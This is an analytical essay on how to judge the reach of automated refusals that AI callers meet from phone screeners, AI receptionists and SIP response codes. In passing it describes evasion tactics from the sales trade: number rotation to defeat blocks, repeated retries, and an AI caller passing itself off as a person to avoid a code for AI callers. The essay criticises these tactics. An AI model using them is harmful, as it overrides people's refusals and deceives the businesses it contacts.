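# How far an automated refusal reaches: this request, this caller, all AI callers, every channel, or only now

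## What an automated refusal says and leaves unsaid

In an automated refusal, software turns down a request on behalf of a person or organisation. The software may be a call screener on a mobile phone, an AI receptionist at a small firm, a web server that denies a request for a page, or an AI agent. Increasingly, the party being refused is also software.

People can already send an AI system on errands that end this way. Google's May 2026 announcement, *A new era for AI Search*, lists home repair among the categories in which users can ask Google to call businesses for them. According to Google's help page on checking prices with AI, the user fills in a form with the service she needs and when, Google calls several nearby providers, and about half an hour later she gets an email with their quotes.

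Sometimes an automated system answers the call. *Have AI Get Prices* (Fisher, 2026) prints the transcript of a call in which Google's system asked a home-repair firm's virtual assistant about a burst outdoor pipe. The virtual assistant asked for a name and address. Google's system had only a ZIP code, but the assistant still told it that there were open slots that afternoon and all day Saturday, and that the diagnostic fee was $69, or $39 for members.

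Suppose a user asks her AI assistant to get a quote for a roof repair on Saturday. The assistant calls a roofing firm, and the firm's AI receptionist says "We can't help with that" and hangs up. The assistant is an AI caller, an AI system that contacts others for a user. The receptionist is a screener, the software that answers first and decides, or helps decide, whether contact goes through. The roofing firm is the refusing party.

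The assistant has four obvious options. It could redial in an hour with the same request (a retry), email the request to the firm (a channel switch), call back and ask for a weekday instead, or stop and report back to the user. Whether any of these disregards the refusal depends on the refusal's reach, meaning which requests, callers, channels and times it covers.

### Five readings of one sentence

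"We can't help with that" could be a request-level refusal, where the caller can't get a roof quote for Saturday but may ask for something else. It could also be a caller-level refusal, which applies to anything this caller asks for, a class-level refusal, which applies to every AI caller, a channel-level refusal, which applies to all business by phone, or a time-limited refusal, which applies only for now.

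A follow-up disregards the refusal if the refusal covers its request, caller, channel and time. If any one of these falls outside the refusal, the follow-up is fair. In the table, each reading limits the refusal in only one of these respects.

| Reading | Redial in an hour, same request | Email the same request | Ring back, ask for a weekday | Report to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request-level: no roof quote for Saturday | Disregards | Disregards | Fair | Fair |
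| Caller-level: not this assistant | Disregards | Disregards | Disregards | Fair |
| Class-level: no AI callers | Disregards | Disregards | Disregards | Fair |
| Channel-level: not by phone | Disregards | Fair | Disregards | Fair |
| Time-limited: not now | Fair, if an hour is long enough | Fair, since an email can wait | Fair, if it waits long enough | Fair |

The caller-level and class-level rows match because the table covers only what this one assistant does. But the user could send a different assistant if the firm refused only this one, whereas she would have to make the call herself if it refused all AI callers.

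Real refusals combine these limits. A firm might turn away AI callers on the phone during working hours but answer their emails. Some of the codes that telephone networks and web servers send back indicate how far a refusal goes, but a spoken refusal has no set place for that information.

Caponetto (2023) gives some reason to start from the request-level reading, arguing in *The pragmatic structure of refusal* that a refusal is always a reply to an earlier request, offer or invitation, and that its function is to stop an obligation from arising. If the firm had agreed, it would have owed the user a quote. The refusal only needs to prevent that obligation.

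Caponetto treats requests for permission separately, because the person who answers them must have authority over the activity, as an owner has over a laptop that somebody wants to borrow. The broader readings of the receptionist's sentence make sense only if the assistant also made a request of this sort, in effect "may I ring you?", and the firm answered that too. Nobody asked this aloud, but Caponetto allows for tacit requests that come with a practice, such as strangers taking hands for *Auld Lang Syne*. A phone call arguably includes one, because it takes up the line of whoever answers. The broader readings are therefore possible, but they need more support than the receptionist's five words provide.

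Even if the refusal covers only this request, "that" might mean Saturday work, roof repairs of this type, or prices over the phone. If the firm does no roof repairs on any day, asking for a weekday instead repeats the refused request.

### Who "this caller" is

A caller-level refusal is hard to obey without knowing who the caller is, and there are at least four candidates.

One way to identify a caller is by phone number. Jobber, which sells software to home-service firms, lets its AI receptionist match an incoming number to the firm's client list, and an owner can restrict the service to a list of trusted numbers. A system like this doesn't recognize the same assistant when it calls from a new number. If a company calls on behalf of thousands of users from one number, the system treats them all as a single caller.

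The refused caller could also be the AI agent, which sounds more natural but works less well because, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, an operator can copy a model's weights and run many instances at once, and agents by default keep no memory between sessions. The assistant that redials in an hour may be a new instance with no record of the refusal. Even during one call, the agent may not be a single entity. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models.

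In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a more clearly defined unit, the agent instance, which is the model together with the memory, tools and interaction history specific to one user. They note that instances of the same model can have different users or behave differently, so they may justify different treatment. That is a decent argument against refusing every copy of an assistant because of one bad call. But a refusal that applies only to one instance may have no effect, because the next call can start a new one.

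Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" and "thick" identity, and want both for purposes of legal liability. Thin identification ties an AI system's act to the human behind it, while thick identification sorts AI agents into lasting units with stable goals of their own. Thin identification matters more for a refusal. If the refusal applies to the user's errand, it still holds after the AI system is restarted, copied or switched to a different model.

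A refusal can also apply to the company that runs the assistant, which is how Google treats it on its help page for businesses. A business owner who says "Please stop calling my business" during an automated call opts out of Google's automated calls, not just calls about that customer's request. Google says it may still call manually to confirm business information. An owner annoyed by one automated call can therefore stop Google from making such calls to the business for other customers.

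The last possibility is that the firm meant to refuse the user herself, in which case she may not call in person either. This is the harshest reading and usually the least believable, because a firm can hardly single out someone it cannot identify. In the transcript that Fisher printed, the firm's system received no identifying details about the customer beyond her ZIP code and the fact that Google was calling for her. Unless the roofing firm was given her name, its receptionist did not refuse the user as a person, and a call from her would be a new request.

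Chan and colleagues suggest tagging an agent's internet calls with the identity of the person who controls it, possibly in a form that reveals only that some real person is responsible. A persistent tag would let a firm turn away one user and keep answering the rest. Without one, firms have to block the number, the company or all AI callers.

### What may stand behind the words

The receptionist's sentence sounds like a decision, and someone may have made one during the call, since an owner can have an AI receptionist pass certain calls to a team member, who then says no. But a decision made that way is probably the least common source of a flat refusal, because firms buy these products so that nobody has to attend to the phone.

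A standing instruction is more likely. Whyte's *Setting Up Caller Disqualification*, a help page of the AI-receptionist company Smith.ai, describes three settings for callers who want something that is not on the firm's list of services. The AI receptionist can take a message from all of them, tell all of them that the request is "not something that you can help with" and end the call, or take messages from most but decline requests for up to 20 named services. So the same question about the same roof could lead the receptionist to take a message or end the call, depending on which option the owner picked during setup, perhaps months ago and without considering AI callers.

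Owners set other limits in advance. Roofr's *Say "hello" to 24/7 phone coverage*, a sales page for an automated receptionist for roofers, shows a setup screen with types of work, a service area and opening hours, including Saturday from 9 to 4. A caller outside the service area could hear the same refusal as one who asks for a day when the business is closed.

A refusal may also come from a default that nobody at the firm chose. Whyte mentions that the Smith.ai receptionist filters out irrelevant services by default, so a family law firm need not tell it to decline requests for haircuts. That default is harmless for the law firm, but if a roofing company's owner forgot to list a type of repair, it could turn away a job the owner would have accepted.

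The last possibility is that the system refused the call by mistake. Roofr promises to filter out "spammers and tire kickers", meaning, in the second case, people who ask about prices with no intention of buying. An AI caller that gives no customer name or street address and asks about price looks much like both. The caller also can't tell from a hang-up what caused it. According to Telecompetitor's *AT&T Begins Testing AI Receptionist to Fight Spam Calls*, AT&T's screener will take a message or disconnect if the caller withholds a name, has the wrong number or fails the owner's criteria.

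Caponetto holds that a refusal succeeds only if it comes from the one who received the request or from someone licensed to reply for them. A receptionist that follows the owner's list has that licence. If it mistakes a homeowner's errand for spam, it misapplies the licence, and the firm would presumably disown the refusal. But the homeowner's assistant cannot tell that the refusal was a mistake, and an AI caller that treats every unwelcome refusal as a glitch will end up obeying none of them. It would help if refusals came with a redress route, a way to dispute them as mistakes. The roofing receptionist hung up without offering one.

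### How a reason narrows the reading

A few more words from the receptionist would settle most of this.

"We're closed" is a refusal only for now, and the firm expects people to call back during opening hours. "We don't do roofs" rules out any request for roof work, so asking for a weekday is pointless and emailing would repeat a request the firm has already declined, but asking about gutters is fine. "We don't speak to bots" refuses all AI callers, but the user can still ring. It doesn't quite settle whether an assistant may send an email, since "speak" could be literal. "Don't contact us again" covers every request and every channel with no end date, and leaves unclear only whom it addresses.

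The reason given for a refusal can also help the caller choose the right next step. Invoca, which sells call-analysis software, found that 48% of the Google AI calls that businesses answered ended without a price. This was most common among home-service firms, many of which explained that they don't give estimates by phone and need to see the job. An assistant that hears this should stop asking for a price and offer to book a visit.

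When a refusal comes without a reason, the closest thing to a worked-out method for judging its reach is in the philosophy of consent, which studies how far a "yes" extends. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry on the subject, starts by observing that a person who lets one visitor into her home has not let in another, and has not agreed to anything else the first visitor might want to do. Consent can also be limited in time, since a "yes" to a kiss does not obviously last through a week's holiday. A "no" is plausibly limited in the same ways.

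Woodard explains in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* that, for the philosopher Dougherty, the scope of consent depends on the evidence that both sides must reasonably accept as bearing on its meaning (convention, context, and what each knows of the other), not on what someone privately intended. The person relying on the consent sometimes has a duty to gather more evidence, which may just mean asking. How much evidence they need depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

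Applied to the roofing call, this means the assistant should check the firm's website for its opening hours, its services and any notice about automated calls. Asking the firm is harder. Once the receptionist has hung up, the assistant would have to call again to ask whether the refusal was about Saturday or about roofs, and the refusal may have ruled out calling again.

The parallel with consent also fails because the starting points differ. Consent is an exception to a standing "no", so where its scope is unclear, the "no" still applies. A business that advertises its number has given something like a standing "yes" to enquiries, and a refusal is an exception to that. This favours reading an unclear refusal narrowly. The counterargument is that the standing "yes" assumed human callers, who get bored and give up, whereas an AI caller can keep redialling with almost no effort.

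Woodard doubts that Dougherty's test gives much guidance in practice. It requires people to weigh conventions, history, stakes and how hard it would be to find out, and the two sides in a dispute will often disagree about what was reasonable. Her worry applies strongly to automated refusals, because the assistant has only a few seconds and one sentence to go on, and the firm is not there to argue its side.

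### Two ways to get it wrong

An AI caller that reads a refusal too narrowly may redial, email and try again on Monday, even though the firm wanted to be left alone. This interrupts the firm and sometimes costs it money. On one of its plans, for example, Jobber charges 79 cents for each conversation beyond the first 30 in a billing cycle, unless the system tags it as spam. One extra call is trivial, but a firm near the top of the search results may get repeated contact on behalf of every user who wants a roof fixed. If the owner then opts out of all automated calls, users who never pestered anyone also lose the option of having an AI call the firm.

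An assistant can also read a refusal too broadly. It tells the user that the firm won't deal with her, when a weekday call or a short email would have got the quote. She misses out on a quote that nobody meant to deny her, and the firm loses a job. Fisher warns businesses that Google may list them under a heading like "Businesses we couldn't reach", with no missed call or lost click to alert them. He sells help with Google listings, so he has reason to exaggerate the danger, but the mechanism is plausible.

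Of these errors, only pestering a firm is easy to notice. The firm knows it is happening and can complain, while a user whose assistant gave up too early hears that the roofers couldn't help and has no reason to doubt it. A developer who tunes an AI caller by counting complaints will therefore make it too timid. But developers also have a commercial incentive to make the caller more persistent, because the user is their customer and the roofing firm is not.

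## Phone screening assistants and AI receptionists

Even if the roofer works alone, with a mobile phone and no AI receptionist, the user's assistant may reach software before it reaches him. Apple, Google and Samsung all make phones that can answer a call from an unfamiliar number, ask who is calling and why, and show the owner the answer as text while the caller waits. Kantra (2026), in *A 30 Million Call Loan Scam Hit My Phone Every Day*, dates Google's version to 2018. Apple's arrived with iOS 26 in September 2025, and Samsung's with the Galaxy S26 in 2026.

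### What happens to a call from an unknown number

On an iPhone, the roofer decides in advance how to treat calls from numbers that are not in his contacts. Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* lists three settings. "Never" lets the phone ring, "Silence" sends the call to voicemail, and "Ask Reason for Calling" screens the call. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, a phone that is screening answers without disturbing him and rings only after the caller has given a name and a reason.

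*Handle iOS Call Screening*, a guide from Regal, a company that sells AI phone agents, quotes what the caller hears. A synthetic voice asks for a name and a reason for calling, and offers to "see if this person is available". After the caller responds, it thanks them and asks them to stay on the line. Meanwhile, the roofer reads the response on his screen. He can answer or ignore the call (Apple, 2025). According to Associated Press' *One Tech Tip*, he can also tap a prepared reply, such as "I'll call you later" or "Send more information", or type his own, and the voice reads it to the caller. If he does nothing, the phone keeps ringing for a while. Most screened calls, Regal says, end with "I'm sorry. This person is not available" and an offer to record an additional message.

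A Pixel owner can have the phone screen certain callers automatically, or tap "Screen call" while it rings. In the automatic version, according to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, the software asks who is calling and why, hangs up if it classifies the call as spam, and otherwise rings the phone and shows the owner the caller's response. In the manual version, the owner follows a live transcript and can pick up, hang up or choose a suggested reply.

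Google publishes what callers may hear after each of these replies, and the wording says a good deal about reach:

- "Is it urgent?" produces the question "Do you need to get a hold of them urgently?" Nobody has refused anything yet, and the caller should answer truthfully.
- "I'll call you back" produces "They can't talk right now, but they'll give you a call later." This is a time-limited refusal, but one that leaves the next call to the owner. An assistant that redials in an hour ignores half of the sentence.
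- "Report as spam" produces "Please remove this number from your mailing and contact list." That is a caller-level refusal with no end date, and the mention of a mailing list suggests that it covers more than phone calls.
- "I can't understand" asks the caller to repeat the answer, so repeating it is exactly what the owner wants.

Samsung's *How to set up and use the Call screening feature* (2026) describes a similar system. An AI-generated voice greets the caller and asks for a name and a purpose, while the phone displays the conversation as it happens. The owner can take over the call, end it, or type messages for the voice to read aloud. With automatic screening on, the phone screens unknown numbers and suspected spam without the owner's input. Samsung's *Galaxy S26 AI experience* adds that the feature ends calls it identifies as spam or scams. PhoneArena reports that if the owner declines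 a call, the assistant tells the caller that the owner isn't available at the moment.

### Four events that can sound alike

The caller's task is easy when the phone's owner picks or types a reply. Without a reply, the calling assistant hears "not available", a prompt to leave a message or a dead line, any of which could have at least four different causes.

| What happened | What the caller may hear | Reading it supports |
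|---|---|---|
| The owner read the explanation and declined | "Not available" on an iPhone or Galaxy; a hang-up or a chance to leave a message on a Pixel | Request-level, possibly time-limited |
| The owner did not look | "Not available" on an iPhone; a chance to leave a message on a Pixel | No refusal; treat as time-limited |
| Software or the phone company judged the call to be spam | A hang-up on a Pixel or Galaxy; voicemail on an iPhone | Caller-level |
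| The screener or the owner did not understand the answer | A request to repeat it, if the owner asks for one; otherwise any of the above | No refusal; a clearer retry is fair |

If the roofer read "quote for a roof repair on Saturday" and pressed decline, the best-supported reading is that he refused only that request, because he knew what it was. He may also have declined because he was driving. "Not available" would fit that case, but an iPhone plays the same message to callers he never wants to hear from. The message is therefore weak evidence of why he declined, or of whether he declined at all. Regal lists only two outcomes once the caller has explained, which are that the owner answers or that this message plays, so it may also play when the owner doesn't respond.

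An owner who misses a screened call hasn't refused the request, because he never saw it. This probably happens often, since TechRadar's *Call Screening in iOS 26 has finally ended my spam call nightmare* reports that the owner has only a few seconds to accept or reject a call after reading the text. Google's phones don't distinguish missed calls from declined ones for the caller either. *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* (Eccles, 2025) describes a Take a Message feature that takes messages from both.

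The phone's owner may not learn afterwards that somebody called. In *PSA*, a post on Apple's developer forum, an iPhone user reported that many screened calls left no missed-call notification on iOS 26.0 and a test version of 26.1. Samsung warns customers that their call list may show missed calls they never noticed, because the AI answered and the caller hung up.

Spam judgements are harder to classify. Google's *Keep your calls private* says a call can be judged spam because it matches Google's database of known spammers and robocallers, or because of what the caller says. A database match is a caller-level refusal, so it covers any request from that number but not a call from the user's own phone. A judgement based on the caller's words is closer to request-level, since a different sentence from the same number might pass. It would still be unfair for the assistant to try new wordings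 until one works, as a spammer would.

A Pixel declines detected spam without alerting its owner, and an iPhone silences calls that the phone company has flagged and files them in a separate spam list. The owner takes no part in either refusal, but it counts because he has delegated the decision. The caller cannot contest the refusal during the call, though on an iPhone the caller can leave a voicemail, which the owner will find if he checks the spam list.

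The remaining possibility is that the explanation failed. Google says Call Screen won't always fully understand or transcribe what a caller said, and an owner who sees a garbled transcript may just let the phone ring. An AI caller built to wait for a human "hello" could also easily fail by saying nothing. Vendors disagree about what an iPhone does when the caller stays silent. Dapta's *Designing Voice Agent Prompts for iOS Call Screening*, another guide for AI phone agents, says the call ends, while Nooks, which sells dialling software to sales teams, found in its own tests that the phone rings anyway after 30 seconds.

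People also have trouble with call screeners. A colleague of an Associated Press journalist complained that delivery drivers hang up when they reach the screener. The journalist answered a screened call because the caller had given the journalist's name, so he assumed it was someone he knew. The call was for a survey, and survey callers have their own problems with screeners.

None of the four events supports reading a refusal as covering all AI callers. These screeners sort calls by the caller's number and answer, and the makers' instructions include nothing about treating a synthetic voice differently from a human one. The "Silence" setting applies to everyone outside the owner's contacts, and those callers can still leave a voicemail. Nothing here suggests that the owner is refusing the phone as a channel, unless the owner types something like "email me instead".

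An assistant could try to infer which event occurred from a second call, but that is unreliable. Apple turns screening off while the phone is roaming and for 24 hours after an emergency call, so a second call that rings straight through does not necessarily mean the owner has changed his mind. Telephone networks have codes for some kinds of refusal, but these may not help because, as Dapta points out, a screened call can appear in the caller's log simply as "answered".

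### Receptionists that turn away a service

Business AI receptionists can be much more exact. One of the three Smith.ai settings that Whyte describes declines named services and takes messages about the rest, which lets an owner limit a refusal to particular requests. In the instructions for new leads (people who are not yet clients), the owner lists the services the firm offers, then the ones to decline. Whyte advises using the second list for related services that people often ask about by mistake. A family law firm that handles divorce and child support, for example, could list criminal defence.

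This law firm's AI receptionist treats a caller who wants a divorce as a possible client. If a caller has a criminal charge, it says that the firm can't help and politely ends the call. If a caller wants a will, which is on neither list, it takes the caller's details and a message without saying whether the firm can help.

The second caller has received a request-level refusal. The list names services rather than people, so he can still call back the next day about child support, which the firm does handle. He shouldn't expect a different answer by emailing about the criminal charge, because the owner has decided that the firm doesn't take such cases. This is the easiest refusal in the section for an AI caller to obey, provided that the receptionist names the service it is declining. A phrase like "not something that you can help with" leaves the caller to guess how broad the excluded category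 is.

The third caller has the opposite problem. The receptionist sounds as if somebody will look into his request, but the firm may have no intention of drafting his will. When the software is set to take a message from everybody, it never refuses a caller. An assistant that tells its user "they took a message and will get back to you" may therefore be passing on a "no" that the owner preferred not to say. If a week passes without a reply, it is sensible for the assistant to tell the user and try another firm.

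Other products combine refusals that differ in reach. CallRail (2026) announced that its receptionist, Voice Assist, can filter out spam, callers outside the firm's service area and "low value leads". The service-area filter depends on where the job is, so the same caller could call back about a job at another address. A "low value" judgement could apply to the job or the person, and the caller is unlikely to find out which. Voice Assist applies the firm's criteria to texts as well as calls, so if the criteria really do exclude the job, a caller who switches from phone to text is only repeating the refused request.

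### Software that answers the screener

Firms that specialize in automated calls have adapted quickly to call screening. Most of them call potential customers on behalf of businesses, unlike a homeowner's assistant seeking a quote, but both encounter the same screeners.

Regal's software transcribes each call live, recognises the iPhone screener from its opening words and keeps the AI agent on the line. In Regal's sample instructions, the agent says it is calling to confirm an appointment with a home-services company, then waits for a person to greet it. If it hears the "not available" message, it leaves a voicemail and ends the call. Dapta recommends answering the screener with one sentence of 12 to 18 words that gives a name, a company and a specific reason for calling. It advises against questions because the phone's owner can't reply at that point.

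Regal's sample instructions for Ethan cover the opening question, the wait and the voicemail prompt, but not a reply that the owner picks or types. If the roofer taps "Send more information", the most useful reply a screener could pass on, Ethan may keep waiting for a "hello". Regal's suggested reports sort screened calls into those that reached voicemail and those that reached the contact, so a business that follows them won't count refusals. Thoughtly, a competitor, at least advises its customers to log "screened but not picked up" separately from voicemail, blocked calls and requests to stop.

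Estimates of how often this matters vary by source. *Getting Past AI Phone Screeners* (2026), a guide from the sales-software company Revenue.io, reports that the share of cold calls that connect fell from 4.8% to 2.3% in a year, and attributes the drop mainly to AI phone screening.

The guide gives no source for these rates, and it counts phone companies' spam labels and third-party apps as screening too. Nooks' *Early Data on iOS Call Screening* reported that voice assistants such as the iPhone's answered only 2.5% of calls for most customers. If that were still true, phone screeners could explain very little of the fall, because most of those calls would have gone unanswered anyway. But Nooks wrote this soon after the iPhone feature appeared, and screening may have spread since. Both companies also have something to sell. Revenue.io promotes its own calling software in the guide and benefits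 if screeners look like a serious problem, while Nooks was reassuring sales teams that they could keep dialling.

Even if the 2.3% is exactly right, the other 97.7% includes calls that owners refused, calls they never looked at, and calls that a phone company sent to voicemail before the phone rang, so it is not a refusal rate.

When the call fails, many of these firms try again or switch channels. Thoughtly's product can follow a missed or screened call with a text or an email, and Thoughtly advises customers in its guide to check first that the person agreed to messages and hasn't opted out. American law has its own rules on what a caller must do after being told "stop". *Getting Past AI Phone Screeners* recommends sending the text 30 to 60 minutes before the call, so that the person recognizes the name on the screen. It also allows two or three calls a day to the same number, at least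 four hours apart, up to eight to ten in total before the salesperson changes strategy.

That guide presents its limits as discipline, and they are disciplined compared with parts of the trade. OneAI's *Pipeline Amplifying AI* advertises software that gets past screeners with "automated number rotation" and retries automatically. Rotation defeats any refusal that blocks a caller by number, whether the owner or a spam database blocked it. It's hard to see an innocent use for rotation after a refusal.

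### Whether to follow up after a screened call

Thoughtly defends following up by arguing that screening is "a trust filter, not a dead end", and the argument has some merit. The roofer could have chosen "Silence" but chose to ask callers for their reasons, so an AI caller that gives an honest reason is doing what he asked. If his phone then rang in an empty van, he never decided whether to take the call, so a follow-up doesn't go against any decision of his. He can read a short text or email when he has time.

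Declining a screened call means more than missing a call from an unknown number, because an owner who has read the transcript knows who is calling and what they want, and has refused. Texting the owner the same request repeats it through a channel the call screener doesn't screen. Calling software usually can't tell a decline from a missed call, so a rule that sends a text after every screened call will repeat the request to everyone who declined it.

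Why people turn on screening also matters. Kantra describes months of daily calls from a loan scam that uses an AI voice. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that the scam made 30 million calls in March 2026 from at least 20,000 numbers. She worries that a good enough AI voice will produce a transcript that looks legitimate. Someone who has had months of such calls is unlikely to welcome a second approach from a machine, even an honest one.

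The follow-up text also often adds little, because an owner who missed the ring can usually find the caller's name and reason later. Google's software saves a transcript of every screened call, Samsung keeps the conversation in the list of recent calls, and an iPhone offers to record a message. A voicemail can add a number to ring back, and leaving one is fair because the owner's own phone offers to record it. A text helps mainly when the call broke off before the caller finished explaining, or when a fault like the one in the forum post left no record of the call.

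Prior dealings affect whether an AI caller turned away by phone may try email. Thoughtly writes for businesses whose contacts filled in a form asking for a quote or an appointment, and people who gave a phone number and an email address for that purpose can expect to hear through both. The homeowner's assistant has no such form, but a roofer who publishes an email address for enquiries has invited such messages from strangers. One email after an unexplained "not available" is reasonable, and so is one more call on another day.

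After that, each unanswered attempt makes an innocent explanation less likely. A roofer who wants the work and missed one call will probably notice the second, or find the voicemail or the email. If he hasn't replied after all of these, the assistant should treat his silence as a refusal of this job and report back to the user. Eight to ten attempts would make sense only if owners kept missing calls they wanted to take, and by the fourth or fifth attempt a salesperson has little reason to believe that.

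## Telephone response codes that state how far a refusal goes

An iPhone can play the same "not available" message after a declined call and a missed one, so the caller can't tell which happened. When a call over the internet fails, however, the caller's software receives a three-digit code. Some of these codes indicate whether the refusal applies to one phone or several, to this caller or all callers, and for the next few minutes or longer.

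The codes belong to the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up and ends internet phone calls. *RFC 3261* (Rosenberg, 2002), one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish their standards, sets out SIP's main rules. The calling software sends an invitation to a number or address. A proxy, a server that routes calls for the other side, passes the invitation on and may "fork" it to several destinations, at once or in turn, such as an office phone, a mobile and a voicemail service.

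Each destination sends back a code. A first digit of 2 means that the call succeeded, 4 that it failed at this destination, and 6 that it failed everywhere. The proxy can keep trying other destinations after a 4. If it receives a 6, it must not try any new ones, should cancel the attempts in progress, and passes the 6 back to the caller rather than any other failure code it has received.

### From "busy here" to "unwanted"

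If the assistant calls the roofer while he has do-not-disturb on, his phone should return 480 (Temporarily Unavailable). If he is on another call, it should return 486 (Busy Here). Both codes indicate a temporary refusal that applies only to this phone. Rosenberg notes in both definitions that the person may be reachable elsewhere, and either response can include a better time to call.

Code 600 (Busy Everywhere) means that the person being called is busy, and it rules out every destination, so their software should send it only if nothing else, including voicemail, will answer. If the person would rather not give a reason, the software should send 603 (Decline) instead, which is about as vague as "not available" because it covers both people who don't want to take the call and people who can't.

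A Retry-After field makes a 603 much clearer by giving the number of seconds until the person expects to be free. One of Rosenberg's examples is 120 seconds with the comment "I'm in a meeting", and another is five hours, followed by one hour of availability. If the roofer's phone returns the first example, an assistant that redials after two minutes is doing what the roofer suggested, but redialing after one minute ignores it. Without the field, a later retry is still reasonable, though the caller has to guess how long to wait. *A SIP Response Code for Unwanted Calls* (Schulzrinne, 2017) treats a 603 as a sign that the called person is temporarily unavailable, such as at dinner or in a meeting.

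Schulzrinne's own code, 607 (Unwanted), is for refusing a call because of who is calling. The roofer presses something like a spam button, and the caller learns that further calls will probably fail too. His phone company may then block the number for him, count the report against the number when it filters other people's calls, or send the report to a complaints database. A "caller" here is a phone number or SIP address, so a 607 can count against every user whose assistant calls from it.

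Software in the network can also reject a call before any phone rings. *A Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Response Code for Rejected Calls* (Burger and Nagda, 2019) defines 608 (Rejected) for this case. The software, which typically scores calls by how likely people are to want them, returns the code with a signed contact card that the caller can use to appeal.

| Code | Request-level | Caller-level | Class-level | Channel-level | Time-limited |
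|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 Temporarily Unavailable | No | No | No | One phone only | Yes |
| 486 Busy Here | No | No | No | One phone only | Yes |
| 600 Busy Everywhere | No | No | No | Every destination of the call | Yes |
| 603 Decline | Possible | Possible | Possible | Every destination of the call | Yes with Retry-After; otherwise likely |
| 607 Unwanted | No | Yes, by number or address | No | Calls and SIP messages | No end date |
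| 608 Rejected | No | Usually, by number | Possible | Calls that this intermediary handles | No end date |

The request-level column is nearly empty because the phone rings before the caller has said what the call is about. An invitation can include an optional subject line, such as "Need more boxes", and the other side can filter on it. But none of the six codes specifically means "not about this", so a roofer who doesn't want Saturday jobs can't say so with a code.

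Whether a 608 response in effect refuses a whole class of callers depends on what the filter measures. Schulzrinne expects filters to consider the length and volume of a number's calls, among other things. A service that makes thousands of short calls for quotes could look suspicious on both measures, so a filter might refuse many AI callers even though nobody had decided to block them.

SIP has a code for refusing one class of callers. *Rejecting Anonymous Requests in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Rosenberg, 2007) defines 433 (Anonymity Disallowed), which means that the other side refused the call because the caller had withheld their identity. The caller's software may try again with the identity showing, but only if its user agrees, since she may value her privacy more than the call. This is a sensible rule for an AI caller too, because the user should decide when getting past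 a refusal requires her to give something up. Rosenberg admits that a telemarketer can get past the code by giving a meaningless name. An AI caller could likewise get past a code for refusing AI callers by passing itself off as a person.

### Who can refuse for every phone

Software on a single phone rarely has enough information to justify the wide effect of a code that begins with 6. Worley (2007) made this argument in *6xx-Class Responses Considered Harmful in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)*, a draft submitted to the internet's standards body. Before a call reaches a phone, it may pass through several forwardings that neither the phone nor its owner can detect, and a code beginning with 6 from that phone ends all of them.

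His main example is a popular desk phone with a "Reject" button. Office phone systems often try a person's phone first and voicemail second. A worker who presses "Reject" presumably wants the ringing to stop, but this phone sent a 603, so the proxy gave up on the call and the caller never got to leave a message. The phone did the same in do-not-disturb mode, even if its owner had set up voicemail for exactly those hours. (The standard already had a better code for that, since the definition of 480 mentions do-not-disturb.)

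The problem is worse in ringing groups, where one person's refusal affects others. If a roofing firm's number rings on four phones and an apprentice declines the call with a 603, the other three phones stop ringing, including the owner's. The apprentice usually doesn't know which other phones are ringing and may have no right to turn away the firm's customers.

Worley wanted phones to replace 6xx codes with the equivalent 4xx codes, such as 600 with 486. Code 603 had no equivalent, so he proposed 441 (Decline Here), which had nearly the same definition but applied only to the phone that sent it. He would keep 6xx codes only where the person refusing had authority over everything the code cancelled. A worker could then refuse for his phone and voicemail together. The proxy would cancel both and send a 4xx code back towards the caller, so the refusal couldn't spread to anyone else's phone.

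Some people who press "Reject" don't want a voicemail either. Worley allows for them but thinks refusing voicemail should rarely be the default. He seems right, because an unwanted voicemail takes the owner a few seconds to deal with, whereas wrongly blocking one may lose the caller. The draft expired in August 2007. The standards body later added 607 and 608, which are also 6xx codes, so an employee who marks a call as unwanted on a shared line can still end it for colleagues.

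Worley was writing about phones, but his principle is also useful for other channels. The apprentice's refusal doesn't stop the assistant from emailing the office. The owner has authority over both the firm's phones and its inbox, so if he has set up the receptionist to refuse AI callers on every channel, that refusal covers email too. A phone company's filter has authority only over the calls it carries for him, not over his email.

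### Why a filter's refusal needs its own code

When Burger and Nagda wrote their standard, filters could already have used 607, but they give several reasons for a separate code. In some countries, phone companies may not be allowed to block a call unless the customer has asked them to, or may block it only if they offer the caller a remedy, so it matters legally who refused the call. A person who refuses a call by mistake can also usually undo it with their own phone company, while a caller blocked by a filter has no relationship with the company that runs it and may not know which company that is.

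Their other reason is that a 607 is supposed to be a person's report, and filters learn partly from such reports. If one filter sends 607s of its own, filters downstream will count them as people's opinions. Burger and Nagda warn that an algorithm can commit the base-rate fallacy, which means relying on a test's accuracy while neglecting how common its target is.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of unwanted calls and wrongly blocks 2% of wanted ones. It handles 10,000 calls on a network where 30% are unwanted, and another 10,000 on a network where only 5% are.

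| | 30% unwanted | 5% unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted calls blocked | 2,850 of 3,000 | 475 of 500 |
| Wanted calls blocked | 140 of 7,000 | 190 of 9,500 |
| Share of blocks that are mistakes | 140 of 2,990, or about 5% | 190 of 665, or about 29% |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns, but its blocks are about six times as likely to be mistakes in the second. If it reported those 665 blocks as 607s, other filters would count them as rejections by the people called, although none of those people had rejected the calls and 190 of the calls were welcome. Those filters might then block the same numbers for their own customers.

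Both rates are realistic. The *Eighth Report and Order* (2025), a rule from the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), cites an industry estimate that the average American consumer gets 13 spam or fraud calls a month. For a person who also gets 30 wanted calls, that is about 30% of all calls. For a roofing office that gets the same 13 and about 250 customer enquiries, it is about 5%, so a filter that works tolerably on the owner's mobile could do real damage on his business line.

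The 29% is an average over everyone the filter blocks, so a particular caller can't treat it as its own chance of being wanted. An assistant with an honest errand for a real homeowner probably has better odds than most, but every spammer would claim the same. The figure supports appealing the block, but not switching to a new number to get past the filter, because that would work just as well for the unwanted 71%.

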